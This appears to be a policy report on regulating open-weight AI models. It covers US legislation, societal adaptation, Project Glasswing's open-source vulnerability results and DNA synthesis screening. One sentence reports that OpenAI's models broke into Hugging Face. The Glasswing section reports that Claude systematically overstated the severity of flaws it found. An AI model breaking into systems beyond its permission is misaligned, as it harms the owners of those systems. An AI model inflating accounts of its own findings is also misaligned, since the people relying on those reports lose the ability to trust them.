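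*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes putting controls into the chips themselves. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads instantly. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because inspectors can find and count them. To prevent abuse, the proposal would require several countries to agree before anyone activated a restriction, along with public logs, independent audits and an expiry date. Such controls would take years to matter, because the computers people already own don't have them.

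### The American debate over open weights

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the agency advised the government to build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and act if their abilities grew.

By the summer of 2026, Congress was considering much stronger powers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A kill switch could have worked on those models because they were closed, but the bill could do little about a model on thousands of private machines.

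In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Many lawmakers thus want American companies to release more open models, while others are trying to make releases harder.

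The Business Software Alliance, a trade group representing businesses that use open models, urged lawmakers to preserve access to them, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would protect those who meet set conditions from liability. If the conditions included testing the model with its safeguards removed, a safe harbour could improve security as well as encourage publication.

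By 4 December there were three major bills, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |
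| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and make developers liable for some harm |

An approval system suits open-weight models in that it acts before the weights are public. But a wrong approval is more serious for these models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. The tests would therefore have to cover the most dangerous version of the model that outsiders could make, as OpenAI's tests did for gpt-oss.

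The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a company downloads and fine-tunes a model, which then accidentally damages another firm's network. The original developer could blame the fine-tuning, and a court would have to decide whose model it was. If courts usually held the original developer liable, fewer companies would publish weights. The rule seems less suited to deliberate attacks, since the attacker intended the harm.

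Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models stay about five months behind closed ones at hacking, they will match closed models that companies have yet to release before those 18 months are over. An emergency order could stop an American company from uploading its weights or make American hosts remove a model.

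### Whether national rules can bind foreign developers

Opponents of American restrictions argue that the rules would hold back Meta and Thinking Machines while Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI, so American developers who want a model to build on would download a Chinese one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly argues that closing access moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

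The opponents are largely right about publication. An American regulator can't stop a company in Beijing from posting a file on a Chinese website. If the best American open model is behind the best Chinese one, blocking the American model prevents little additional harm. The case for blocking is stronger when an American company is about to publish a model that no foreign developer can match.

But governments can do more about how people use foreign models. Many customers reach Chinese models through hosting companies, and a government can order the hosts on its territory to check customers, filter requests or drop a model, whoever developed it. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, even if they are based elsewhere and charge nothing. A Chinese company with no property in Europe could ignore a fine, but European customers and hosts might not want to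 risk using or hosting its models.

Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes their strategy as giving away the weights and selling the services around them. A company that hopes to sell cloud services in Europe or the United States may accept testing in return for market access, but one that earns most of its money in China has less reason to.

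None of this would stop a criminal who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately. Only a company's own government can prevent it from publishing a dangerous model. If China or the United States acts alone, developers in the other country can still publish an equally capable model, so restricting a dangerous ability for long would take an agreement between the two.

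## Preparing society before an ability becomes public

Without such an agreement, hospitals, software makers and laboratories have to assume that dangerous abilities will eventually be available to anyone. They can still reduce the harm, and most ways of doing so work no matter who has the weights.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of reducing the dangers of AI. One is to change which abilities developers create and who can use them, as refusals, filters and closed weights do. The other, which they call adaptation, is to accept that an ability will spread and to change the world around it. They compare this to climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

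They expect restrictions on models to become less practical because training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to afford to build a capable model, a government would have more developers to supervise.

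In their account, harm happens in stages. Someone uses a dangerous ability, the attempt succeeds and causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. One of their examples is a terrorist group using AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The biological column below applies the same scheme to measures that the AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

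| | Attack on a power grid | Release of an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Countries agree to track and prosecute attackers together | DNA suppliers check orders and customers |
| Defend | Operators use AI to find and repair flaws, and warn each other of attacks | Governments stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses |
| Remedy | Hospitals have backup power, and engineers practise restarting the grid | Health services spot the outbreak early and quickly expand production of vaccines and treatments |

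A hospital with a working generator can keep treating patients during a blackout, regardless of which model the attackers used or whether its developer could have recalled it. Of the measures in the table, only using AI to find flaws requires a capable model, and that model could be open or closed.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep adapting, which means noticing a new risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. This can be slow. For example, countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

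### The adaptation buffer

How much a society can prepare depends on how much warning it gets. In 2025 Toner named this warning period the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can see that an ability is coming and ends when the ability is widespread. The buffer can be longer than the capability lag, because tests may show that models are close to an ability before any model fully has it. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for the ability to help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had said its models were on the verge of it.

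Better forecasts and tests can lengthen a buffer by making it start earlier, and keeping the most capable models private for a while can make it end later. Toner wants governments and companies to use the time for large projects, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure to deal with AI-driven attacks and planning how the economy would recover from one.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use a buffer. Anthropic (2026) launched it on 7 April with Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and others. Members used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws.

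Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives some results for the roughly 50 partners that had access by then. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

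Anthropic also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities itself and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the latest counts on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
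|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The number of reported flaws not known to be fixed rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At three a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear this backlog, though some of the reports will turn out to be wrong.

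VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft repaired in their own products, so the public figures may miss most of Glasswing's benefit. Outsiders also can't use these figures to check that benefit. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic responds to such criticism by saying that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk.

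VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into many devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities. Claude also exaggerates how serious its findings are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to be critical, but these are the maintainers' own judgements.

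VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were never much use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time.

Anthropic agrees that finding flaws is no longer the difficult part. People have to confirm each one, and some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Other companies are helping to repair open-source code, and IBM's subsidiary Red Hat had dealt with 400 flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

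### Which systems get repaired in time

A fix protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview from 7 April, and the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at attacking browsers, were public by 28 August. That gave them a buffer of 143 days. For any one flaw,

days exposed = days before the search starts + days to find and confirm + days to fix + days to install − 143

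A negative answer means that the owner had time to spare. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. That is probably too low, because the average can't include flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so the table also includes 90 days, the usual deadline before researchers publish a flaw. The other times are invented for illustration. Finding and confirming the flaw takes 45 days. Installing the fix takes anywhere from a week, for a browser that updates itself, to six months, for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has to test every change.

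| System | Days to install | Search starts 7 April, 14-day fix | Search starts 7 April, 90-day fix | Search starts 21 August, 14-day fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 7 | 77 days to spare | 1 day to spare | Exposed for 59 days |
| Company server | 30 | 54 days to spare | Exposed for 22 days | Exposed for 82 days |
| Hospital scanner | 180 | Exposed for 96 days | Exposed for 172 days | Exposed for 232 days |
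| Router its maker no longer supports | Never | Exposed until replaced | Exposed until replaced | Exposed until replaced |

The last column covers companies outside Glasswing. On 21 August, Anthropic let its large business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, only a week before GLM-5.3's weights became public. These companies could have searched with weaker models earlier, so the column applies only to flaws those models would have missed.

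Attackers still have to find the flaw in an exposed system, but a published fix shows them where to look. Researchers have used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's fixes into working attacks. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can do this from other public clues too, so maintainers can no longer count on keeping a flaw quiet while they prepare a release. The hospital scanner is therefore worse off than if nobody had found its flaw, because attackers get both a description of the problem and a model that can exploit it while the manufacturer is still testing the fix.

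The hospital can reduce the danger before the fix arrives, for example by disconnecting the scanner from the internet. Anthropic recommends measures of this kind, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login, because they don't depend on any one fix arriving in time. In *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), OpenSSF draws a similar lesson from recent flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. It calls fixes only the beginning and asks policymakers for sustained investment.

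### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so preventing an attack matters more. Someone who used an AI model to design a virus would still need to make it, and might buy the DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. These checks, called synthesis screening, work equally well whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

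NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software by trying to get dangerous orders past it. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

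The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New ones will have to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, apart from limited offline use. Like the proposals to build controls into AI chips, this requirement doesn't affect existing machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises this problem in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises a report in *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require it.

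The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to use a certified supplier. Suppliers that also serve federally funded researchers may decide to screen all their customers, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would help close this gap. NIST's work depends on money that Congress hasn't guaranteed.

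An American rule can't bind foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep their American customers. This would give screening rules an advantage over rules for open-weight models, because a supplier has to ship a physical product and wants to be paid for it.

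These preparations are taking much longer than open-weight developers take to catch up. The White House issued the policy 15 months after its own deadline, and it won't be fully in force until October 2027, more than two years after Toner thought the buffer had begun. One of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 is for over 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

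Screening is also only the first measure in the table's biological column. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also covers detection, response and recovery, along with prevention. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls the US biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

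### Whether defence can keep up

Defenders can lose even with a long buffer if defending takes far more resources than attacking. A hospital has to deal with every flaw because an intruder needs only one that is unrepaired. The imbalance may be worse in biology, Amodei's main worry about open weights, and the slow progress of DNA screening supports his concern.

The long-term prospects are better in computer security, because developers can use the same models to catch flaws before they release software. Anthropic thinks this will eventually make software much safer than it is now, and that the danger lies in the years before then, when people find flaws faster than they repair them. The growing backlog of open-source reports is consistent with slow repairs, but it is too early to tell whether software will become safer in the long run.

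Toner is unsure that adaptation will be enough. Several dangerous abilities might arrive within a few years of each other, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. In the second case, society would have almost no time to prepare, because anyone could already have the weights.

Early access also tends to go to organisations that are already well protected. Most of Glasswing's named founding members are large technology companies with their own security teams, and the organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This is reasonable, since every additional user is another possible leak. Including large technology companies also helps many people outside Glasswing, because a hospital that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes it. But Microsoft won't fix the booking system that a local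 firm wrote for the hospital ten years ago.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an attempt to reach more organisations without giving them the model. Security companies are building Mythos 5 into products that return only a specific result, such as a proposed fix or an alert, so a customer can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic is also offering $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software. The credits pay for more use of Claude to help write and test fixes, but volunteer maintainers still need time to review them.

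### Control as a way to buy time

Both Glasswing's head start and the products that return only fixes depend on Anthropic's control of the weights, so control is still necessary even when society adapts. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for this reason, and Toner supports keeping the most capable models private for months or years before equivalents become public.

Toner opposes trying to permanently prevent a dangerous ability from spreading. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI ability would face the same problem as the cost of reaching that level fell. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require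 Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though uranium is hard to obtain and enrich.

Controlling a model temporarily is much easier for a developer or government than controlling it permanently, but it only works if defenders use the time. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, about as long as maintainers take on average to fix one serious flaw, which left no time to find the flaw or install the fix. Glasswing's 143 days were enough to fix a browser, but not a hospital scanner. A developer planning to hold back a model could start from such figures and ask which systems the model endangers, how long their owners need to repair them, and who will do the work.

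It should also expect to have less time than planned, because a thief or a competitor can end the buffer without warning. That is a reason to start with the slowest repairs, which in biology take years and can begin before any particular model exists.
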